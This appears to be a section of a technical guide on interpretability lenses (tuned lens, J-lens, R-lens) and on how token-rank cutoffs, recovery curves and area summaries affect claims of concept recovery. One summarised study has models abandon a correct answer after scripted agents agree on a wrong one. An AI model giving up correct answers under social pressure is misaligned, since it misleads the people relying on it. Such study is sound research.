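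To save memory, they can compare only the model's most probable tokens. On GPT-2 Small, using 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and raised the final-layer divergence only from 0.043 to 0.054. This shortcut is risky for rank measurements because the training loss excludes tokens outside the 256, so an irrelevant token could rise to the top of the list without increasing the loss. Their other version also samples tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, which avoids this problem but uses more resources.

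Even a well-trained tuned lens may not produce stable token ranks. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared their lenses with an ordinary tuned lens on GPT-2 Small. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The table shows averages over 12 layers.

| Lens | Divergence from model output | Same top token as ordinary lens | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
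| Ordinary tuned lens | 0.543 | 100% | 1.00 |
| $r = 64$ | 0.600 | 70% | 0.42 |
| $r = 384$ | 0.539 | 79% | 0.57 |

The last lens has as many learned matrix values as the ordinary one and predicts the output equally well, yet the two order the vocabulary quite differently. This is probably because the KL divergence depends mostly on probable tokens and barely constrains the order of less probable ones. The token for an intermediate concept is often one of the less probable ones, so anyone who reports its rank under a tuned lens should train the lens several times and check how much the rank changes.

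### The J-lens

The J-lens replaces training with derivatives. For an intermediate vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ and a late-layer vector $z_{t'}$ at position $t'$, the Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in component $i$ of the late vector for each unit of a very small change in component $j$ of the intermediate one. The J-lens matrix is an average of these tables:

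$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers many prompts, all source positions $t$, and every target position $t'$ from the source onward.

Averaging over prompts matters because, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way that particular prompt uses the concept. If the Jacobian were calculated only on the prompt about the colour of the fourth planet, strengthening the Mars direction would make the answer "red" more likely, so the lens might translate Mars as "red". In most other text, strengthening that direction has little effect on "red" but often makes the word "Mars" more likely later on, so averaging dilutes the link to "red" and keeps the link to "Mars".

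Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A derivative of only the next-word output would capture little of this.

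#### Calculating the matrix

The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues provide comes down to five steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and save the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. Pick one component $i$ of the late-layer vectors, add up its values over all positions, and run a backward pass. This calculates the derivative of the sum with respect to every saved vector.
3. At each layer, average the derivatives over the source positions. This gives row $i$ of that layer's matrix for the prompt.
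4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every component to complete the matrices.
5. Repeat everything for the other prompts and average the matrices.

A transformer processes text from left to right, so a vector cannot affect earlier positions, and the derivatives at those positions are zero. Step 2 can therefore sum over all positions. The formula averages over target positions, while the pseudocode sums over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) makes this difference explicit by writing the fitted matrix as a sum. If every prompt has 128 tokens and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum is 64.5 times the average. The final normalization removes this factor, so it doesn't affect the ranks.

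By default, Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. They tried between 1 and 1,000 sequences and found only modest improvements beyond 10. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2-medium the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need roughly 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

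Each prompt requires $d$ backward passes, though a computer can process many of them together, and one pass covers all layers. Three examples give an idea of the cost:

- For GPT-2-medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* estimates 6.7 hours for 1,000 prompts on one modest graphics processor.
- Nanda fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with only four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 processors. He did not check the result thoroughly.
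- *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published lens for a model with vectors of length 6,144, took nearly nine minutes per prompt on eight H200s.

Applying a finished J-lens is cheap. The extra multiplication by $J_\ell$ takes $2d^2$ operations, about 2% more than the logit lens on GPT-2-medium.

#### Where the derivative ends

Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the penultimate layer for their default lens. They found that including the last layer sometimes increased the number of meaningless tokens in the lists, perhaps because that layer specializes in adjusting next-token predictions. But a comment in their pseudocode gives the final layer as the default, so anyone replicating the method should set the target layer explicitly.

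If the J-lens targets the penultimate layer, its matrix at that layer is the identity, so it gives the same scores there as the logit lens. With this target, the J-lens also omits the last layer's update. It maps an early vector into the penultimate layer's coordinates and then, like the logit lens, decodes the result as if those coordinates matched the final layer's.

#### What a single matrix leaves out

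A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but the lens multiplies the resulting matrix by a whole vector. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give one justification for this. Let $f(h)$ be the late-layer state that follows from an intermediate state $h$. If the intermediate states have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average derivative is exactly the slope of the best straight-line fit:

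$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

"Cov" stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. One error remains because the real relationship is curved, and another because real states aren't Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in early layers, which could help explain why the J-lens works poorly there.

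This result seems to conflict with Nanda's argument that derivatives work better than regression, which would find a best straight-line fit like this one. He says regression predicts what the model will be computing by the end, so it picks up associated concepts that later layers add, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that extra processing. But with Gaussian states, averaging the derivatives would give the same matrix as the regression. The two can still differ in practice because real states aren't Gaussian, and because the late state in a transformer depends on vectors at other positions as well as the single intermediate vector assumed in the result. The derivative holds those other vectors fixed, while in a simple regression they vary along with the first. Nanda's explanation is plausible, but it depends on these departures from the simple case.

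A single average can also hide large differences between positions. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of source-target pairs accounted for most of the total effect. In some of these pairs, the source and target were at the same or nearly the same position. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or received information from many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* divides each layer's vectors into eight clusters, calculates a separate average Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned or chosen weights. Both variants change the matrix, which can change the ranks, so a paper that reports J-lens ranks needs to specify which version it used.

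### The R-lens

J-lens lists from early layers contain many meaningless tokens. Those layers may not yet represent anything a word could describe, or errors may build up as the derivative passes back through many layers. The R-lens, released in August 2026, is based on the second explanation. It is fitted the same way as the J-lens but replaces three derivative rules with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

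The replacement rules aim to preserve the total as they move backward. If you multiply each input by its slope and add up the results, you should get the output. Ordinary derivatives often fail this test:

| Operation | Output | Inputs times ordinary slopes | Inputs times R-lens slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing a vector $x$ | norm($x$) | 0 | norm($x$) |
| Applying the SiLU function to −2 | −0.24 | +0.18 | −0.24 |
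| Multiplying 3 by 4 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The R-lens's first rule is to treat the divisor in normalization as a constant, which turns normalization into ordinary rescaling. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so without this rule the slope in the vector's own direction would be zero, even though the vector determines the whole output.

The second rule applies to SiLU, a function in the feed-forward part of many models. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of −2, the factor is about 0.12. The ordinary slope includes the change in this factor, which makes the slope slightly negative and gives the input's contribution the wrong sign. The R-lens holds the factor constant, so the slope is about 0.12.

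The third rule applies where the feed-forward part multiplies two numbers. The product's ordinary slope with respect to each number is the other number, so the calculation would count the product twice. The R-lens therefore halves both slopes.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight models, pairs each R-lens with a J-lens fitted on the same 25 prompts with the same target layer. The model's forward calculation is identical in each pair, so in models with one feed-forward network per layer, any difference between the two lenses' token lists comes from the derivative rules. Mixture-of-experts models, which choose among several networks, need extra rules. For two of these models, the collection uses the R-lens settings that worked best in tests, including a fourfold increase in one part of the derivative. The J-lens had no similar adjustment, which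 may give the R-lens an advantage.

The extra computation is negligible. The drawback is that the R-lens matrix now estimates how much each component contributes under a particular set of rules for assigning contributions, instead of what a small change would do to the late layers.

### What changes a rank

Gong and colleagues write out the J-lens score of a token $w$ for models that use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by its typical component size $r$ and then multiplies each component by a learned gain:

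$$s_w = \frac{\langle J_\ell^\top \Gamma u_w,\; h \rangle}{r(J_\ell h)}$$

$\Gamma$ holds the gains, and $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The divisor is the same for every token, so neither it nor the softmax changes the token ranking. Multiplying $h$ or $J_\ell$ by a positive constant also leaves the ranking unchanged. Other changes to $J_\ell$, or changes to the gains or the unembedding rows, can alter it.

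A toy example with two components and four tokens shows how. The unembedding rows are:

| Token | Row |
|---|---|
| Mars (target) | (0, 1) |
| planet | (0.5, 0.5) |
| red | (1, 0) |
| the | (−1, 0) |

The intermediate vector is $h = (3, 1)$, and for now all the gains are 1. The logit lens gives the target, "Mars", a score of $0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. "Planet" scores 2, "red" scores 3 and "the" scores −3, so "Mars" is at rank 3.

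Now suppose the remaining layers swap the two components, so that the final vector is $(1, 3)$. The logit lens misses this because it leaves out the remaining updates, which here add up to $(-2, 2)$. The Jacobian of a swap is the swap itself:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Mars" now scores 3, "planet" 2, "red" 1 and "the" −1, so the target is at rank 1. Normalization divides all the scores by $\sqrt{5}$, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Neither step changes the ranks. The probability of "Mars" is about 19% with the logit lens and 45% with the J-lens.

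Changing other parts of the calculation can undo the improvement:

| Change to the J-lens calculation | Mars | planet | red | the | Rank of "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gain of 4 on the first component | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| Row for "planet" twice as long | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Offset of (3, 0) | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | −4 | 3 |

Omitting the gains would therefore give the wrong ranks, although omitting the divisor would not change them. Row lengths can also favour whole groups of tokens. Nanda suggests that English words may have slightly longer rows than their translations, perhaps because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, and they would reach the top $k$ more often. If English words have that advantage everywhere, an English word near the top after a French prompt is weaker evidence.

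The tuned lens adds an offset, so a token's rank depends on the length of the state as well as its direction. In the toy example, the offset pushes "Mars" down to rank 3, but if $h$ is ten times as long, the vector before normalization is $(13, 30)$ and "Mars" is first again. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix was almost the identity and the offset alone accounted for the tuned lens's better predictions. The offset is the same for every prompt, so we can't learn anything about a particular state from that improvement. Older models such as GPT-2 also add an offset in their final normalization and subtract the average of the vector's components, and both can affect the ranks.

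A lens can average derivatives before or after the output step. The J-lens averages derivatives of the late-layer vector and applies normalization afterwards. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that averaging derivatives of the token scores is a different operation, because the derivative of the normalization depends on the context. That approach would give different weights to prompts with different late-layer vectors, and the resulting lens could rank the vocabulary differently.

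### Checking the implementation

Mistakes in a lens are hard to notice because the output often still looks reasonable. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for different stages of one model's training, describes four failed attempts caused by wrong conventions, such as whether "layer 20" means the vector entering or leaving that layer. Every attempt produced plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

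Replacing the matrix with the identity and removing any offset should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and the logit lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's output. For the J-lens, one can also change an intermediate vector slightly, run the rest of the model and compare the resulting change with the calculated derivative. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the identity test matched the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives were correct to within about one part in a million. That precision required 64-bit arithmetic, because GPT-2's late-layer vectors are so large that 32-bit rounding hides small changes. The R-lens would fail the derivative test by design, so its matrix needs to be compared with a published one.

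Experimenters don't need to fit a lens if someone has already published one for their model. The *jacobian-lens* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has J-lenses for a range of models. The lens must match the exact version of the model, because the average Jacobian is specific to a checkpoint, meaning one saved set of the model's weights (*U-Space*, 2026). An old lens may still be usable after further training changes those weights, however. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data they found no significant difference. They measured how well the lens predicted the output, so these results don't guarantee that the rank of an intermediate concept would stay the same.

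## Setting the rank cutoff: strict and loose criteria

A lens gives each target a rank, but the experimenter has to decide which ranks count as recovery. Published cutoffs for similar questions range from 1 to 100, and lower cutoffs are stricter. Searching more layers and positions, or accepting more word forms as matches, loosens the criterion even if the cutoff stays the same.

### What different cutoffs mean

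In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used a cutoff of 100 on models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. The table shows how much of the vocabulary several cutoffs accept at those two sizes and in GPT-2.

| Cutoff | GPT-2 (50,257 tokens) | 128,256 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.0008% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.008% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
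| 1,000 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Each share is also the probability that a randomly placed token passes in a single state, although searching more layers and positions raises it.

A cutoff of 1 accepts only the highest-scoring token in each state, unless there is a tie. This suits an experimenter who wants to know which word a state represents most strongly, but a state can represent several things at once. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, its J-lens lists included "halfway" and "done" as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". A cutoff of 1 would accept at most one of these four words at any one layer and position.

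A list of 10 tokens is short enough for a person to read. The interactive plots that Gurnee and colleagues published show the top token in each cell and the top 10 on hover. Passing a cutoff of 10 therefore roughly means that someone looking at the right layer and position could have noticed the target token without knowing what to look for.

With a cutoff of 100, the list of tokens is too long to interpret reliably, because it will contain many suggestive words that could be read in several different ways. The measurement is still useful for the narrower question of whether a word chosen in advance outscores at least 99.8% of the vocabulary.

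With a cutoff of 1,000, many words on the same theme may pass. If a state represents anything to do with space, "Mars", "Venus" and "orbit" could all be in the top thousand, so finding "Mars" there may only show that the state represents the topic. The experimenter then has to show that the target passes more often than comparable words. Ni and Zou do this even with a cutoff of 100, by subtracting the rate for a control word in the same category.

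### The recovery curve

A target in the top 10 is also in the top 100, so the recovery rate $R(k)$ never falls as the cutoff $k$ grows. It reaches 100% when $k$ equals the size of the vocabulary, even for a lens that orders the vocabulary at random. Any lens can therefore reach a recovery rate of 90% at some cutoff.

Plotting $R(k)$ against $k$ gives the recovery curve, which steps up at each target's best rank by the share of targets with that best rank. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, which makes sense because moving a target from rank 10 to rank 1 matters far more than moving it from 1,010 to 1,001. The curve preserves all the best ranks but not which target had which rank, so two lenses with identical curves may have recovered different words.

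Two results with the same $k$ may not be comparable, because researchers combine the cutoff with different search and scoring rules. To compare a model's written reasoning with its internal states, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a tuned lens and counts an intermediate concept as present if its first token is in the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. This criterion is loose in its cutoff, its search and its target. Ni and Zou also use 100, but they read one position and average over a band of layers, so a concept that appears at only one layer scores low.

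Some top-$k$ scores don't measure the share of targets found. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) takes the top 50 logit-lens tokens, filters them and measures their overlap with a subject's attributes from Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues use the six prompt sets of Gurnee and colleagues with a cutoff of 10, but they count the combinations of layer and position where the concept appears:

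$$\mathrm{ICR} = \left|\{(\ell,t) : \text{the top 10 at } (\ell,t) \text{ contains the concept}\}\right|$$

By this formula, the intermediate-concept recall rate is an average number of cells per concept, not a percentage of concepts. The ordinary J-lens scored 40.07 on the multilingual set and 4.70 on the association set. Suppose one lens finds one concept in 40 cells and misses another, while a second lens finds both in 10 cells each. The first lens averages 20 cells and the second averages 10, but their pass@10 scores are 50% and 100%. Longer prompts and deeper models also have more cells to count.

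### A test of several cutoffs

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model receives its input one character at a time. Many models can still answer questions in this unfamiliar form. Yang and colleagues proposed that the model reassembles the words internally. They looked for those words in its intermediate states and checked how much their results depended on the cutoff.

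Their targets were the tokens that the ordinary tokenizer would have produced from the same question, with each distinct token counted once. At every layer, they multiplied the vector at each character position by the model's input embedding matrix, which has one row per token and normally turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network. They chose this matrix over the unembedding matrix because they expected a reassembled word to resemble the vector the model normally receives for it. They then took the $K$ highest-scoring tokens at each position and pooled them. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of targets and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the pooled set at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

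$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

The main experiments used $K = 5$ with three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the recovery score at each model's best layer.

| Question set | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8% | 53.8% | 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 55.4% | 71.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4% | 51.1% | 55.9% |
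| OpenbookQA | 95.7% | 51.6% | 58.6% |

Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, and its score stayed high in later layers. Llama recovered about a quarter of the words early and most of the rest in its middle to late layers, where its score rose sharply.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with $K$ set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Larger values necessarily gave higher scores at every layer, but the layer where recovery began and the shape of the curve across layers hardly changed. They explain that a small $K$ is a stricter test, while a large one finds more words but accepts less confident predictions. They chose 5 as a balance.

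The starting layer hardly moved as the cutoff changed, which is good evidence that the timing of recovery doesn't depend on it. If words climbed the list slowly, they would enter the top 20 several layers before reaching rank 1, so they probably jump from far down the list to the top within a few layers. The percentages in the table still depend on $K$, however.

The published sweep curves also cover only Gemma, whose recovery scores are near 96%. The cutoff could matter more for Qwen. Its recovery scores are the lowest of the three models, but splitting the input into characters reduced its accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 31 to 36 for Llama. This may be because many of Qwen's words rank just below fifth place, which a sweep on Qwen would test.

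#### Other ways to tighten the criterion

Yang and colleagues applied $K$ separately at each character position, so the pooled list was much longer than $K$. A 60-character question could yield up to 300 different tokens at $K = 5$ and up to 1,200 at $K = 20$. A word could also count as recovered because it appeared at a position far from its own letters. To test the effect of this, they accepted a word only if it appeared at the positions of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the order of the models and the pattern across layers stayed the same.

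The length of the target tokens also affects the score. In Qwen, the peak recovery score was 86% for two-character tokens but 39% for tokens with five or more characters. In Llama it fell from 89% to 72%, while Gemma showed no steady decline. Two experimenters using the same model and $K$ could therefore get very different scores if one used longer tokens.

#### Recovery and use

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depend on the recovered words. They removed each word's direction from the vectors at its character positions, from a chosen layer through the last one. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers and much less when it started later. In Llama, removing the quarter of words that appear early lowered accuracy a lot, but removal after the late rise had little effect. The words that bring Llama's score up to its peak are therefore largely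 redundant for answering the question, and a higher recovery rate at a later layer doesn't mean that the layer matters more.

Qwen2.5-7B has different input and output embedding matrices. Yang and colleagues detected words with the input matrix but removed them with the output matrix, so the direction they removed was not exactly the one they had used to detect the word.

In another experiment, they blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, which lowered recovery scores in all three models. They also blocked attention between the letters of "France" in a question about its capital, and the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18. Without the blocking, nine of the ten most probable next tokens were forms or fragments of "Paris", including "paris", "PARIS", "Par" and the Chinese name. A different concept could therefore miss a top-10 cutoff because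 forms or fragments of one word fill most of the list.

### Normalized area

To compare lenses without choosing one cutoff, Gurnee and colleagues calculate pass@k over a range of k values and take the area under the recovery curve on a logarithmic axis. They scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the target first scores 1.

The area has a simple formula if we use the exact staircase and stop at some ceiling $K$, the largest cutoff included. Take a target with best rank $r$, one of $N$ targets. It adds nothing to the curve at cutoffs below $r$ and adds $1/N$ to its height from $r$ onward. On the logarithmic axis, it therefore contributes a rectangle with height $1/N$ that runs from $\log r$ to $\log K$. The rectangle's width is $\log K - \log r$, or zero if the target ranks below the ceiling. Adding up the rectangles and dividing by the full width of the plot, $\log K$, gives the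 normalized area:

$$A(K) = \frac{1}{\log K}\int_0^{\log K} R(e^x)\,dx = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right)$$

The integral uses natural logarithms, but any base gives the same result because the formula contains only a ratio. Each target thus earns a credit between 0 and 1, and the normalized area is the average credit:

| Best rank | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100,000 |
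|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Doubling a target's rank lowers its score by the same amount wherever it starts, as long as the new rank doesn't pass the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the score drops by 0.10 whether the target moves from rank 1 to 2 or from 400 to 800.

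Raising the ceiling (the largest $k$) never lowers the score. A target at rank 100 scores 0 with a ceiling of 100 but 0.60 with a ceiling of 100,000. Gurnee and colleagues don't give the ceiling where they define their score. The scores in their plot are still comparable across lenses if the ceiling was the same for all of them, but comparing those scores with a normalized area from another paper requires knowing the ceiling.

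A normalized area of 0.5 doesn't mean that the lens found half the targets. With a ceiling of 1,000, every target could be at about rank 32, or half could be at rank 1 and the other half below rank 1,000. The two cases have the same area but very different curves. If every target ranks within the ceiling, the score depends only on the ceiling and the geometric mean of the ranks, $g$:

$$A(K) = 1 - \frac{\log g}{\log K}$$

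### When two curves cross

The following example uses invented ranks for two lenses and the same five targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 1 | 1 | 300 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Lens B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

Lens A ranks two targets first and the others far down the list. Lens B ranks no target first but places all of them in the top 20. Lens A has the higher recovery rate for cutoffs from 1 to 4, and lens B does from 5 until lens A also reaches 100% at 5,000. Someone who chose the cutoff after seeing these ranks could make either lens look better.

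Two other common summaries don't need a cutoff. The mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by each rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A target at rank 1 contributes 1, a target at rank 2 contributes 0.5 and a target at rank 100 contributes 0.01. The median rank is the middle rank after sorting, which is where the recovery curve reaches 50%. The summaries disagree about which lens is better:

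| Measure | Lens A | Lens B | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40% | 0% | A |
| Pass@10 | 40% | 80% | B |
| Pass@1,000 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.40 | 0.16 | A |
| Median rank | 300 | 5 | B |
| Normalized area, ceiling 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Normalized area, ceiling 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.71 | B |

For lens B with a ceiling of 1,000, the three targets at rank 5 score 0.767 each, the one at rank 8 scores 0.699 and the one at rank 20 scores 0.566, for an average of 0.71. The two lenses tie at a ceiling of about 27, so which lens scores higher depends on the ceiling, just as it would depend on $k$.

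The spacing of the cutoffs can also affect the area. If pass@k is calculated only at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and the points are joined with straight lines, Lens B scores 0.77 instead of 0.71. This is because the line from 0% at $k = 1$ to 80% at $k = 10$ is above zero even at cutoffs where the lens's actual pass@k is 0%. The formula based on individual ranks avoids this problem.

The disagreement between mean reciprocal rank and normalized area comes from how much weight each gives to different parts of the curve. Both are weighted averages of $R(k)$. In the mean reciprocal rank, the weight at $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, so half the total weight is on $k = 1$. In the normalized area, it is $\log((k+1)/k)/\log K$ for every $k$ below the ceiling. The weights add up as follows:

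| Cutoffs | Mean reciprocal rank | Area, ceiling 10 | Area, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| 10 to 99 | 9% | 0% | 33% |
| 100 to 999 | 0.9% | 0% | 33% |
| 1,000 and above | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Mean reciprocal rank is therefore a strict summary, and normalized area can be strict or loose depending on its ceiling. A lens with the higher curve at every cutoff scores higher on all these averages, so the choice of average matters mainly when the curves cross.

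The median doesn't reflect most of the curve. If lens B's worst target moved from rank 20 to rank 20,000, its median would still be 5. But if lens A's third target moved from rank 300 to rank 1, its median would fall by the same amount. The median is useful for describing a typical target, as long as the reader can also see how many targets did much worse.

Which lens is better depends on how it is used. Lens A is more useful to someone who will look only at the top token, because it shows the right word there for two targets and lens B shows it for none. An automatic monitor that searches the top 20 tokens for words on a watchlist would do better with lens B, although it would also raise more false alarms.

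Ni and Zou found a similar reversal with real lenses. In their experiment, a model first completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou tested whether models that adopted the wrong answer still represented the original intermediate concept, Spain in this example.

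For the Gemma model, the share of readings with the concept in the top 100 exceeded the control word's share by 0.24 with the J-lens and by only 0.05 with the logit lens. But when Ni and Zou compared the two words' ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens separated them slightly better than the J-lens did. For Qwen3.6-27B, the top-100 differences were 0.22 with the J-lens and 0.00 with the logit lens, yet the lenses separated the words about equally well without the cutoff. The logit lens therefore still ranked the concept above the control, but usually too low to reach the top 100.

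### Ranking among a few candidates

An experimenter can also rank the target within a short list of alternatives instead of the whole vocabulary. The target's rank in the short list can never be worse, because every token in the list is also in the vocabulary, and it can be much better. Suppose the target is at rank 9,000 in the vocabulary and three alternatives are at ranks 12,000, 15,000 and 40,000. The target ranks first among the four, but someone reading only the top of the full list would not see it.

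Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used this kind of ranking to find where models choose an answer to a multiple-choice question. They applied the logit lens at the position just before the answer and ranked only the letters of the four options. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

At each layer, they measured the average rank of the option the model eventually chose and how often the correct option ranked first. In most cases, both improved abruptly at a layer that was the same across datasets for a given model. They call this the hard decision layer and define it as the layer where the chosen option's average rank improves most. In Qwen3-4B, it was layer 25 of 36. On CommonsenseQA, the chosen option's average rank improved there from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order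 of four options, to 1.01. Accuracy rose from 26% to 87%.

With so few candidates, a random ordering often succeeds. Accuracy before the decision layer was mostly close to chance, including when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the number of options. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on the QASC dataset.

| Options | Random ordering | Before the decision layer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
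| 3 | 33% | 32% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 64% |

A cutoff of 1 is much less demanding when ranking four options than when ranking a full vocabulary, and a cutoff of 4 would accept all four options. A paper that reports "rank 1" therefore has to report how many tokens were ranked.

In a multiple-choice test, the full-vocabulary rank of "B" depends both on whether the model is about to output a letter and on which letter it favors. A restricted ranking of only the four letters isolates the second factor. But it doesn't show whether the state represents any of the letters strongly, because all four might be thousands of places down the full ranking before the decision layer.

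The choice of candidates also determines how hard the test is. An experimenter trying to recover "Mars" as an intermediate concept could rank it against the other seven planets. If "Mars" ranked 600th in the vocabulary and every other planet ranked worse than 2,000th, "Mars" would fail a cutoff of 100 but rank first of the eight planets. Ranking first would be fair evidence that the state distinguishes Mars from other planets. Ranking "Mars" against seven kitchen utensils would be a much easier test, because a state that represented only the topic of astronomy could pass it.

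A short list can miss the right answer when it appears in another form. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that intermediate layers might represent an option as "b", "second" or "B)", which their ranking doesn't count. The model may therefore have begun to choose in the early layers, even though accuracy there is near 25%. Accuracy also depends on the labels. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 70% after the decision layer to 72% at the final layer with letters, and from 57% to 77% with Roman numerals.

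In another version, without fixed options, Qwen3-4B wrote out solutions to mathematical word problems. The analysis followed the ten most likely output tokens and left a gap wherever a token was outside the top 10 at an earlier layer. The top token still settled at around layer 25, but the change was less pronounced and the other nine showed no clear pattern. The task and the ranking changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

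### What to report

The experimenter needs to fix the main cutoff before seeing the test results. If the first choice doesn't work on development data, it can be changed before testing, as Ni and Zou did. They had planned to use a cutoff of 10, but no layer of their first model, Qwen3.5-4B, met their requirement for inclusion on the development data. They switched to 100 before running any test, kept it for the other models and disclosed the change. No intermediate concept appeared in both the development and test data, so the test results could not have influenced the choice. The failure at 10 also means that the concept was usually not prominent enough for someone reading a short list to notice.

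Reporting the full recovery curve shows whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff. The curve should start at $k = 1$ and continue far enough to show where the missed targets rank. If the paper also gives a normalized area under the curve, it has to state the ceiling and whether the calculation used individual ranks or a set of sampled cutoffs. If the ranking includes only some tokens, the paper has to list them.

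The most useful thing to publish is a file with each target's best rank and the vocabulary size. Other researchers can use it to calculate the recovery rate at any cutoff and the normalized area at any ceiling. If the file also identifies the targets, researchers can check whether two lenses found the same words.

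## Choosing where to search and working out the chance level

Searching more layers or positions makes the criterion easier to meet even when $k$ stays the same, because each addition can improve a target's best rank but never worsen it. Irrelevant words also become more likely to pass by chance. To judge a recovery rate, a reader therefore needs the chance level, which is the rate the same search would give if the states carried no information about the targets.

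### Search rules

| Rule | Example | Places per target |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | Control experiments by Gong and colleagues | 1 |
| Layer band fixed in advance, one position | Their main test on Llama-3.1-8B | 26 |
| Any layer, one position | The six prompt sets of Gurnee and colleagues | 25 |
| Any layer, any position | Their experiments with instructed thoughts | 25 for each token of text |

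Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, so "any layer" in their paper means any of those 25. If someone repeats the measurement on all 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, "any layer" becomes a looser rule.

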